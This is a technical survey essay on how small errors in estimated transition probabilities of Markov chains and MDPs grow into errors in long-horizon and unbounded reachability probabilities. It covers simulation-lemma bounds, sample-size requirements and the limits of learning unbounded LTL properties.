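# Sensitivity of Long-Horizon Reachability Probabilities to Small Errors in Transition Probabilities

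## Markov models, reachability and what counts as a small error

Probabilistic model checking is a family of methods for computing the probability of an event in a system with random behaviour, such as an airbag failing to deploy or a server taking more than a second to reply. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and specifies the event in a formal language, and a program computes the event's probability. The first algorithms date from the 1980s and were used mainly to check randomised computer programs. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how the method spread to pacemakers, spacecraft, railway equipment and mobile robots, and to models that researchers learned from data, such as models of the habits of diabetes patients with insulin pumps.

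The program treats the model's probabilities as exact, but in practice they seldom are. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the need for exact probabilities as often prohibitive. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) argue in *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* that a Markov model of a real system often involves unwarranted precision and may lead to conclusions that the evidence does not support. How much this matters depends on how far a small error in the probabilities can change the answer, especially over a long or unlimited time horizon.

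### Chains, actions and policies

A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, regardless of earlier states. For example, a machine with one job to do can be working, failed or finished. At each step, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.9, finishes with probability 0.099 and fails with probability 0.001. The failed and finished states are absorbing, which means that a run never leaves them. The expected absorption time is the mean number of steps a run takes to enter an absorbing state. Here it is ten, because a working machine has a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step.

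A Markov decision process (MDP) adds an agent that picks an action at each step, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, uses a small MDP as a running example. In one version, a system prepares for a task and then attempts it by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends the system back to prepare again. The risky procedure succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each.

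A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing a policy, such as "always take the safe procedure", leaves no choices open and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Policies may also be randomized or depend on the past, but a policy with one fixed action per state is always enough to attain the highest reachability probability, and another such policy attains the lowest.

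### Reachability with and without a horizon

A reachability probability is the chance that a run from a given start visits a target state. The target may be good, like success, or bad, like failure. The probability can be limited to visits within a horizon of H steps, or it can be unbounded and include visits at any time.

The machine's probability of failing within one step is 0.001. Within two steps it is 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0019, because the machine must still be working after the first step to fail on the second. Within ten steps it is about 0.0065. Let x be the unbounded probability, which is the probability that the machine ever fails. The machine can fail on the first step, with probability 0.001, or keep working, with probability 0.9, and fail later with probability x. So x = 0.9x + 0.001, which gives x = 0.01.

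The same reasoning works for any finite chain. First set aside the target states, where the probability is 1, and the states from which no path leads to the target, where it is 0. The rest are undecided. Let x be the list of their unknown probabilities, let the matrix Q hold the probabilities of moving from one undecided state to another, and let b hold each one's chance of hitting the target in a single step. Then

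x = Qx + b.

In the example of Forejt and colleagues, the undecided states under the policy that always takes the safe procedure are "preparing" and "ready". Preparing always leads to ready, so both states have the same probability of success, x. From ready, x = 0.6x + 0.3, which gives x = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the policy that always takes the risky procedure. Changing the horizon can change the best policy as well as the probability of success. With time for only one attempt, the risky procedure is better because it succeeds with probability 0.5, while the safe one succeeds with probability 0.3.

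Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, restate the textbook theorem that this equation has exactly one solution. The theorem holds only because of the sorting step, as an example in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) shows. Suppose two states lead only to themselves and each other, with probability one half each, and the target is elsewhere. Each state's equation sets its probability equal to the average of both, so any shared value, such as 0, 0.4 or 1, is a solution. The correct value is 0, but we can determine this only by knowing which transitions are possible, and a learned model can get that wrong.

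Many tools use value iteration instead of solving the equation directly. They start from zero and repeatedly apply the equation's right-hand side; after i rounds, the result is the probability of reaching the target within i steps. When Forejt and colleagues stopped as soon as a round changed no value by more than 0.001, they got 0.74849 after 23 rounds, 0.00151 below the true 0.75. This arithmetic error occurs even when every input is exact, and newer tools control it by computing an upper bound alongside the lower one.

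Discounting weights each further step into the future by a factor γ below 1, so that later events count for less. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, describes this equivalently as giving the run a chance of 1 − γ at every step of moving to an absorbing state. With γ = 0.99, the machine's unbounded failure probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0091.

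Engineers write the properties in formal languages called temporal logics. LTL (linear temporal logic) describes single runs, for example "failure never occurs". CTL (computation tree logic) describes the different futures possible from a state, for example "whatever happens, it remains possible to finish". PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, adds thresholds, such as "the probability of ever failing is at most 0.01". A PCTL formula is either true or false of a model, so a tiny numerical error can reverse the result when the true probability is near the threshold.

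### Probabilities from counts

The simplest way to estimate transition probabilities is to watch the system and count its transitions. If it left state i 1,000 times and went to state j 99 of those times, the estimate for that transition is 0.099. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that the resulting chain is the one most likely to have produced the observed run, apart from parts of the model that are unreachable from the start.

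When transition probabilities are estimated by counting, a transition that never occurred in the data gets an estimate of exactly zero. The chance of watching the machine for 1,000 steps from the working state without seeing a failure is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives the general form, (1 − p)^y for a transition of probability p and y samples. Reducing the chance of missing the machine's failures to below 5% takes 2,995 observed steps. If the failure probability were one in a million, it would take about three million. Nobody knows the failure probability in advance, which is why Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, stress that a rare transition can stay unobserved for arbitrarily long.

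Once the zero is in the model, verification gives a failure probability of 0 at every horizon. This result is correct for the learned chain, in which the machine cannot fail.

*On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) describes a common remedy, which is to add a small constant to every count. Adding 1 to each of the three counts from the working state turns zero failures in 1,000 into 1/1,003, or about 0.000997. This is close to the true 0.001 only by chance, since the same data would give the same estimate if the true probability were one in a million. The remedy is also safe only if the modeller already knows which transitions are possible, because adding the constant to the counts from the finished state gives finished machines a small chance of failing, and over an unlimited horizon every machine in the learned chain eventually fails.

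A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior guess instead. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) describes the posterior as a weighted sum of that guess and the observed frequency. If a guess of 0.002 has the weight of 500 observations, and 1,000 real observations then show no failure, the estimate is about 0.00067. This is no longer zero, but for a rare event the estimate still depends mostly on the guess.

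Statistical methods can attach a margin of error to an estimate. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the estimate lies within a chosen error of the true value with a chosen confidence. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, which implies that the coin's bias probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. They describe the usual procedure for MDPs as a loop that counts transitions, turns the counts into a range for each probability, computes bounds on the reachability probability, and gathers more data if the bounds are too far apart. The ranges define an interval MDP, which a tool evaluates by the worst choice within them. A margin of 0.001 on every transition probability covers only single steps, so one still has to work out the resulting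 margin on the reachability probability.

### Three kinds of small error

Suppose the true probability of a transition is 0.000001 and the estimate is 0.000002. The absolute error (the difference between the two) is 0.000001, which looks negligible, but the relative error (the difference divided by the true probability) is 100%. Which error matters depends on the rest of the model.

Chatterjee defines an absolute and a relative distance between two chains. The absolute distance is the largest difference in any transition probability. The relative one, called the ratio distance, is the largest factor by which any transition probability in one chain exceeds its counterpart in the other, minus one, so a doubling and a halving both count as 100%. If every nonzero transition probability in both chains is at least η, the ratio distance is at most the absolute distance divided by η. An absolute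 error of 0.001 is therefore at most a 1% distortion when every transition has probability 0.1 or more, but it can be a 1000% distortion when some have probability 0.0001. Relative errors also compound, so a 100% increase followed by a 150% increase is a 400% increase overall.

The support is the set of transitions with probability above zero, and a perturbation that neither adds nor removes any of them is support-preserving. Changing the support is a different kind of error. Removing a transition of probability 0.000001 is as small an absolute error as doubling its probability, but it makes the ratio distance infinite. Forejt and colleagues explain that the support needs separate treatment because whether a reachability probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1 depends only on which transitions are possible.

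Chatterjee argues that it is often realistic to assume a known support, because the designers of a reactive system typically know which variables can change at each step even when they do not know how often. That is plausible for an engineered controller but much harder to defend for the behaviour of insulin-pump patients, where the data may be the only evidence of what can happen. Kueffner and colleagues call a system a "grey box" when its support is known but its probabilities are not, and a "black box" when even the support is unknown.

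A single measure of one-step error is still useful, and the standard choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states, so small errors in the same direction add up. If a learned distribution is 0.001 too high for two next states and 0.001 too low for two others, the largest error in any entry is 0.001, but the total variation distance is 0.002. The one-step error δ of a learned model is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between its next-state distribution and the true one.

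The machine shows how much δ leaves open. Each of the three learned chains below has a one-step error of exactly 0.001.

| Chain | Keeps working | Finishes | Fails | Probability of ever failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| Learned, failure estimate correct | 0.901 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.0101 |
| Learned, failure estimate doubled | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.0200 |
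| Learned, failure never observed | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

In the first learned chain, the failure probability is only slightly off, but even this error would change whether the machine meets a requirement that the probability be at most 0.01. In the other two, the failure probability is off by 0.01, ten times the error in any single step. One overestimates it, and the other puts it at zero for a machine that fails one time in a hundred.

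All three mistakes would pass a check that accepts any model with δ no greater than 0.001. Anyone who relies on a verified probability therefore needs to know how wrong it can be for a given one-step error δ, and which features of the model determine that.

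## How errors accumulate in a machine that may fail at every step

A machine with two states, working and failed, is enough to show how a small one-step error grows with the horizon. The failed state is absorbing. The true machine never fails, while the learned machine fails with probability δ = 0.0001 at each step. An engineer could learn this model from ordinary data by watching the true machine for 9,998 steps and adding 1 to each of the two transition counts to avoid an estimate of zero. The estimated failure probability is then exactly 1/10,000.

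The one-step error is also 0.0001. To survive H steps, the learned machine must avoid failure H times in a row, which has probability (1 − δ)^H. It therefore fails within H steps with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^H.

The correct answer is always 0, but this value is about 0.01 for 100 steps, 0.095 for 1,000 and 0.63 for 10,000. With no limit on the number of steps, it is 1, because (1 − δ)^H shrinks towards 0 as H grows.

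### The jump at an unlimited horizon

At any fixed horizon, a more accurate model gives a more accurate failure probability. If δ falls to one in a million, the learned machine's probability of failing within 10,000 steps falls from 0.63 to 0.01, and at one in a billion it is 0.00001. The unbounded probability, however, is 1 for every δ above zero and 0 only when δ is exactly zero. A smaller δ only delays the failure. The learned machine has an even chance of failing within about 6,900 steps when δ is 0.0001, and within about 690 million steps when δ is one in a billion.

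Chatterjee uses the same pair of chains to prove that long-run probabilities can jump in this way. The proof concerns the probability that a run visits the second state infinitely often, which here equals the probability of ever reaching it, because a run never leaves that state. The jump requires a change of support, which here means that the learned machine has a transition the true one lacks. Chatterjee also shows that when both chains have the same support, the difference between their long-run probabilities goes to 0 as the error in the transition probabilities goes to 0. Suppose the true machine fails with probability 0.0001 per step and the learned one with probability 0.0002. Both eventually fail with probability 1, so the learned machine gives exactly the right long-run probability, but the probabilities of failing within 10,000 steps are 0.63 for the true machine and 0.86 for the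 learned one.

In the original example, the learned model predicts failures in a machine that cannot fail. Exchanging the two machines makes the mistake more dangerous, because the learned machine then cannot fail while the true one has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps. The error is the same size in both cases, and the same bounds apply.

### Why a probability is wrong by at most Hδ

The general bound comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It is called the simulation lemma because it limits the error from simulating a system with a learned model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the clearest derivation, which tracks how much two distributions overlap.

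The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For one step of the machine, the smaller probabilities are 0.9999 for working and 0 for failing, so the overlap is 0.9999. In general, the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, so a one-step error of δ gives an overlap of at least 1 − δ from every state.

In each chain, the probability of a path of H steps is the product of its H transition probabilities. The smaller of the two products is at least the product of the smaller factors at each step. The overlap of the two path distributions is the sum of the smaller path probabilities, so it is at least the sum of these lower bounds over all paths. Summing over the last step first gives a factor of at least 1 − δ, whatever state comes before it. Each earlier step contributes another factor of at least 1 − δ, so the overlap is at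 least (1 − δ)^H. Lobel and Parr do this calculation for the state at a given step. Doing it for whole paths covers any event in the first H steps, including a visit to the target at any point.

The overlapping part of the two distributions contributes equally to the probability of any event, so only the remainder can cause a difference:

|true probability − learned probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^H ≤ Hδ.

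For the two-state machine, the first inequality is an equality, so no bound that uses only δ and H can be smaller. The simpler bound Hδ is nearly exact when it is small. At 100 steps it is 0.01, and the true error is 0.00995. At 10,000 steps the true error is 0.63, but the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no error in a probability can exceed 1.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the linear form, capped at 1, to a method that simulates each candidate action H steps ahead and scores the result between 0 and 1. With perfect scoring, 100 steps and a one-step error of 0.0001, each candidate's expected score is wrong by at most 0.01, so the method picks the best candidate whenever its true expected score is more than 0.02 above every other candidate's.

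In an MDP, the same bound holds for every fixed policy if δ is the largest error over all states and actions. It also holds for the highest and lowest reachability probabilities. Lobel and Parr point out that a policy chosen with the learned model can fall short of the best policy by as much as twice the bound, because the model's estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

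The bound is a worst case, and many errors of size δ change the failure probability far less. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an exact formula for discounted rewards that shows why. Adapted to the probability of failing within H steps, the formula sums one term per step. Each term is the probability that the learned model misplaces, weighted by how much the learned failure probability differs between the states involved, and averaged over the states the true system visits.

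Suppose the two-state machine has k steps left after the current one. The learned failure probability is then 1 − (1 − δ)^k from the working state and 1 from the failed state, a difference of (1 − δ)^k. Moving δ of probability from the working state to the failed state therefore adds δ(1 − δ)^k to the error. Summing these terms for k from 0 to H − 1 gives 1 − (1 − δ)^H, as before. If the machine instead had two working states with the same chance of failing, a model could confuse them at every step without changing the failure probability. The two-state machine attains the worst case because all the misplaced probability moves from a state where failure is avoidable to one where it is certain.

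### Why a sum of rewards is wrong by about δH²/2

Reinforcement learning usually concerns a sum of rewards rather than a single probability. Suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it begins in the working state. Over H steps, the true machine earns H. The learned machine is still working after t steps with probability (1 − δ)^t, so its expected reward on the next step is lower by 1 − (1 − δ)^t, or roughly tδ. Adding these differences from t = 0 to t = H − 1 gives about δH(H − 1)/2, which is close to δH²/2.

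| Horizon H | Error in failure probability | Linear bound Hδ | Error in summed reward | Quadratic bound δH(H − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.0952 | 0.1 | 48.3 | 49.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 1 | 3,679 | 4,999.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 10 | 90,000 | 499,995 |

The error in the summed reward grows quadratically with H because a machine that fails early loses all of its later rewards. A machine that fails on the first of 10,000 steps loses nearly 10,000 in reward, while one that fails near the end loses almost nothing. The timing of a failure does not affect the failure probability, because each failed run counts once. Averaging the reward over the H steps removes one factor of H and leaves an error of about δH/2.

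Lobel and Parr give both the quadratic bound and a sharper one for summed rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H)/δ.

The sharper bound equals the exact loss on the two-state machine. At 100,000 steps it is 90,000, while the quadratic bound is 499,995, five times the largest total the machine could accumulate. The linear bound is enough for a safety claim about the probability of failure, but a claim about total cost, downtime or output requires one of the bounds for sums.

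### The original lemma of Kearns and Singh

The simulation lemma first appeared, in a different form, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002; manuscript dated January 1998). Kearns and Singh wanted to show that an agent can learn to act well in an unknown MDP in a reasonable number of steps. Their algorithm counts transitions until it has visited some states often enough to estimate their transition probabilities reliably, then plans with a model of those states. The lemma determines how accurate the estimates must be.

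It requires every single transition probability and every mean reward to be correct to within a constant times

(ε / (N·H·G))²,

where N is the number of states, G is the largest possible return over H steps and ε is the error that the user will accept in the return. The return is either an average or a discounted sum of rewards. The average case covers only policies whose average reward settles within H steps. Read in the other direction, the lemma gives an error in the return that grows in proportion to H and to the square root of the error in the transition probabilities. It contains no bound of the form δH².

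The square root comes from how Kearns and Singh treat rare transitions. They exclude every path that uses a transition with probability at or below a cut-off β, which introduces an error of up to about βNHG. On the remaining paths, an absolute error of α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most α/β, which can compound over H steps. A larger β reduces this relative error but excludes more paths. Kearns and Singh balance the two effects by choosing β = √α.

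For two states, 100 steps, a return of at most 1 and an accepted error of 0.01, the constants in their proof require each transition probability to be correct to within about 0.000000000017. The overlap argument allows a one-step error of 0.0001, nearly six million times larger. The stricter requirement was enough for their purpose of showing that the amount of data needed grows polynomially, not exponentially. In their result, the number of visits needed to each state grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16.

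Kearns and Singh also used a version of the two-state machine in which a reward replaces the failure. At each step, an agent in a state without reward has a small probability Δ of moving to an absorbing state with a large reward. It needs on the order of 1/Δ steps to get there, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a high return much sooner. For the machine with δ = 0.0001, the corresponding time is 10,000 steps, which is also the horizon at which the linear bound reaches 1.

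### The discounted bound and the tight one

Over an unlimited horizon, rewards can add up to infinity, and discounting keeps the total finite. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 1,000 for γ = 0.999. If the model's rewards are correct and only its transitions are wrong, the standard discounted form of the simulation lemma bounds the error in the total by

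γδ / (1 − γ)².

The usual proof compares the two models one step at a time. Misplacing δ of probability at one step changes the expected reward by at most δ times the largest reward still to come, γ/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every later step, and summing the discounted errors gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 999, so a model with a one-step error of a tenth of a percent could be wrong by almost the entire possible total. Doubling δ gives 1,998, nearly twice the largest error that can occur. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the assumption that the model can misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step, even after the total misplaced exceeds 1. Using the overlap (1 − δ)^t at step t instead, they obtain

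1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.999 this is about 500 when δ is 0.001 and about 666 when δ is 0.002.

Lobel and Parr prove that this bound is tight with the two-state machine. The true machine works forever and earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1,000. The learned machine fails with probability 0.001 per step and earns nothing afterwards. Discounting by 0.999 has the same effect as stopping the run with probability 0.001 at every step, so adding the failures roughly doubles the chance that the rewards end at any given step. The learned total falls to about 500, and the error equals the bound. When δ is small compared with 1 − γ, the standard bound and this one nearly agree. At δ = 0.0001, they are 99.9 and 90.8. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as showing that the standard bound's dependence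 on the horizon is tight. This is true only for small errors, where the standard bound is the best linear approximation.

Whether the error in the lemma grows linearly or quadratically with the horizon depends on the unit used to measure it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure it against the largest reward for a single step and describe it as growing quadratically with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). They credit the standard discounted form of the lemma to Kearns and Singh, and give the quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. Jiang measures the error against the largest possible total reward, which itself grows with the effective horizon, and calls the accumulation linear and the best one can hope for in general.

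A discounted failure probability is at most 1, so the linear bound keeps only one factor of the effective horizon and equals γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.999, while the learned machine's discounted failure probability is about 0.5. At a fixed γ, the error does go to 0 as δ goes to 0, because discounting gives little weight to failures in the distant future.

### How many visits the bound requires

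Suppose an engineer has watched a machine without seeing a failure and wants to show that it fails with probability at most 1% over 10,000 steps. By the linear bound, it is enough to show that the failure probability per step is at most one in a million. If that probability were higher, the machine would have less than a 5% chance of getting through about 3 million visits to the working state without a failure, by the calculation in the previous section. About 3 million failure-free visits therefore establish the claim with 95% confidence.

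The usual statistical method requires far more. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that programs for verifying MDPs from samples mostly rely on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For n samples and 95% confidence, it puts the true probability within

√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the observed frequency. Reducing this margin to one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion visits, some 600,000 times as many. Applied to the 3 million clean visits, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 0.00078 per step. Over 10,000 steps, that allows a failure probability of 99.96%.

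The two methods differ because Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how rare the event is. A single observation of an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, and the inequality has to hold there too. For a one-in-a-million event, the variance is about 250,000 times smaller. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires a number of visits that grows with 1/δ², while the direct calculation for zero failures requires a number that grows with 1/δ. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend replacing Hoeffding's inequality with intervals designed for counts, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each count and is especially narrow near 0 and 1. With no failures, its standard two-sided form needs about 3.7 million visits, because it allows half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

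The 3 million figure assumes that the engineer fixes the number of visits in advance. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million visits. If the engineer extends the test to 4.7 million visits after a failure and accepts the machine if there are no more, a machine just above the limit has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on verifying MDPs from samples. They prove that if one recomputes a standard interval, such as Hoeffding's or Clopper–Pearson, after every sample, then for some transition probabilities the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence. In their tests it needed on average 50 times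 fewer samples than the previous best method, which also avoided the mistake but divided the allowed error probability inefficiently among the repeated checks.

When a model has too many states to estimate its transition probabilities by counting, the error bound loses accuracy in another way. Jiang notes that total variation distance is hard to minimise directly, so the theory usually relies on models that maximise the probability of the data. This makes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence small instead, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence. For the two-state machine with δ = 0.0001, the KL divergence is also about 0.0001, so the inequality gives a bound of 0.0071, about 70 times the true distance. Over 100 steps, the linear bound then allows an error of 0.71 in the failure probability, while the actual error is 0.01.

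The choice of statistics also affects how the data requirement grows with the horizon. Three million visits correspond to 300 clean runs of 10,000 steps each. A horizon of 100,000 steps requires 30 million visits, which is again 300 full runs. An engineer who ignored the transitions and only counted clean runs would need 299, so learning a model saves no data in this case. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs grows from about 184 million to 1.84 billion when the horizon increases from 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

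In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that such linear growth was unavoidable for an agent learning a near-optimal policy, even if the total reward of a run never exceeds 1. Reachability probabilities fit this condition, since a run can earn 1 on its first visit to the target and nothing otherwise. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved the conjecture with an algorithm that needs a number of runs growing only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, then showed that the number of runs need not depend on the horizon at all. Their guarantee is impractical for large models, because the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of states. Each run still takes H steps,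 so the total number of observed steps grows with the horizon. Without extra assumptions, no finite number of steps is enough for an unlimited horizon.

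## Why finite data cannot settle some unbounded-horizon questions

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a learner needs extra assumptions for every LTL property with an unlimited horizon. The proof uses pairs of almost identical MDPs that require opposite policies.

### Two buttons and a rare exit

In the simplest pair of MDPs, an agent starts in a waiting state and presses a red or green button at each step. In the "red" MDP, the red button leads to the goal with probability 0.001, the green button leads to a trap with probability 0.001, and otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. In the "green" MDP, the green button leads to the goal and the red one to the trap, with the same probabilities. Once the agent reaches the goal or the trap, it stays there.

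Always pressing red reaches the goal with probability 1 in the red MDP and 0 in the green one, although the one-step error between them is only 0.001. The agent leaves the waiting state at the same rate in both MDPs, and the button it presses when it leaves leads to the goal in exactly one of them. Any policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1, even if the policy is randomized or depends on the past, so no policy can be within 0.1 of the best in both.

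Until the learner observes an exit, its data are the same in both MDPs: a series of button presses after which nothing happened. If p is the probability of an exit at each press, N samples contain no exit with probability at least (1 − p)^N. Whatever policy the learner then chooses is bad in one of the MDPs, so in at least one of them it chooses badly at least half the time. To keep the risk of a bad policy below r in both, it needs

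N ≥ ln(2r) / ln(1 − p).

| Exit probability p | Chance that 1,000 samples contain no exit | Minimum samples for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 23,025 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 2.3 million |

For this pair, a learner can achieve the minimum risk, exactly half of (1 − p)^N, if it keeps pressing buttons and tosses a coin when it never observes an exit. But the learner does not know p, and for any number of samples fixed in advance, some p is small enough to bring this risk close to one half. With a million samples and a p of one in a hundred million, the learner has a 99% chance of observing no exit, so in one of the two MDPs its chance of choosing well is at most about 50.5%.

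If an exit is certain to exist, the learner can wait for one, which takes 1/p steps on average. But in a third MDP, where neither button does anything, it would wait forever. Any rule that makes it give up there after some finite time would also make it give up too early in the red and green MDPs when p is small enough.

### Which properties a learner can handle

A finite horizon removes the difficulty because an exit too rare to appear in the data has little effect on the probability of success within that horizon. Suppose the agent has 100 steps to reach the goal. The correct button succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, and the wrong one never does. If p is below about 0.0001, the correct button succeeds less than 1% of the time, so a learner that accepts an error of 0.01 can press either button. If p is larger, about 23,000 samples keep the risk of choosing wrongly below 5%.

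The theorem of Yang and colleagues generalises both halves of this example. They call an LTL property PAC-learnable if some algorithm finds a near-optimal policy in every MDP, with any chosen accuracy and confidence. The number of samples must grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and with the accuracy and confidence demanded, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities. They prove that a property is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the property.

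"The pole stays up for 100 steps" is finitary, but "the car eventually reaches the goal" is not, because a car that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later. "Failure never occurs" is also not finitary, because no finite run can confirm it.

For finitary properties, Yang and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when a run satisfies the property and apply an existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards. For every other property, they show that some run satisfies or violates the property by repeating a loop forever, and that leaving the loop at any point would reverse the outcome. For example, waiting forever satisfies "never enter the trap", but entering the trap after any number of steps violates it. They build the loop and its two exits into a pair of MDPs like the red and green ones, so the same minimum number of samples applies. A concurrent theorem by Alur and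 colleagues shows only that at least one safety property is not learnable. Yang and colleagues' result covers every non-finitary formula, so choosing a simpler unbounded property does not avoid the problem.

### Experiments with 15 algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing learning algorithms, which combined five ways of turning an LTL property into rewards with three standard learning rules. On the two-button problem, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they estimated how often the algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best, repeating the run until the estimate's standard deviation was at most 0.01.

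For each p, the success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew, and smaller values of p required more samples. Yang and colleagues describe the growth in required samples as exponential, but they spaced the values of p geometrically, so a requirement proportional to 1/p would also look exponential. The theoretical minimum number of samples for a 90% success rate is proportional to 1/p for small p, and rises from 16 at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001.

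The same pattern appeared on a grid where the agent sometimes fails to move. This is weaker evidence about rare transitions, because the agent's chance of moving was never below about 10%. The experiments show that the amount of data the algorithms need depends on a probability the user does not know, and the proof shows that no algorithm can avoid this.

### A known lower bound on every transition probability

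If the learner knows that every possible transition has probability at least p_min, it can calculate how many samples it needs. With a p_min of 0.001, 2,302 samples are enough for the two-button problem at a 5% risk.

The same assumption makes statistical model checking possible over an unlimited horizon. Statistical model checking estimates a probability by simulating many runs and counting how many satisfy the property. Each run would end after 1,000 steps if that were the horizon, but with an unlimited horizon, a run that has not reached the target may still reach it later, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. The program can safely stop a run that has entered a closed set (a set of states with no way out) and visited every state in it.

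Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, gave the first such method for unbounded properties of MDPs. Their algorithm requires p_min and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions, and it returns lower and upper bounds on the best reachability probability with a PAC guarantee. For an MDP with three states, two actions per state, a p_min of 0.01 and a total risk of error of 5%, their formula lets the algorithm treat a set as closed only after a run of about 10^58 steps. Their experiments tested only a version of the method that has access to the full model.

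In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) reduced the amount of simulation needed for Markov chains and removed the need to know the number of states, |S|. They describe the earlier requirement as growing like (1/p_min)^|S|, which is the waiting time in the worst case, when the only way out is a path through all the states and each step has probability p_min. With ten states and a p_min of 0.01, it is 10^20.

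Daca and colleagues' own test uses what happens during the run. In their example, a run moves back and forth between two states, t and u. The probability of reaching the target is 0.5 if neither state has an exit, but 1 if one of them has an exit to the target, however rare. An exit has probability at least p_min, so the chance of visiting its state k times without taking it is at most (1 − p_min)^k. With a p_min of 0.01, 459 visits to each state reduce this chance below 1%, and they round this number up to 500.

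A run can pass through many sets that look closed for a while, and the test could wrongly stop the run at any of them. The test therefore requires more visits each time the suspected set changes. For a total risk of 1% and a p_min of 0.01, it requires 528 visits to each state of the first set, and this number rises by 69 with each later set. The program may still stop a run that would have reached the target, but it never counts a run as successful by mistake, so the expected estimate is too low by at most the chosen risk. If the target is a failure, this error makes the system look safer than it is.

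On standard benchmarks, Daca and colleagues checked a communication protocol with more than 40 million states in 89 seconds, while the exact calculation in PRISM, a widely used model checker, exceeded the 15-minute limit. The method of Brázdil and colleagues ran out of time on even the smallest benchmarks. The new test is slow when closed sets are large, because it must visit every state in them many times. On an artificial chain that ends in a ring of states, it took 8 seconds for a ring of five states and 431 seconds for a ring of 500, while PRISM took about a second for either. On another chain with only 39 states, where runs take about half a million steps on average, the new test ran out of time and PRISM took two seconds. The test's worst-case running time is still exponential in the size of the closed set, but it takes that long only on systems that show the worst-case behavior.

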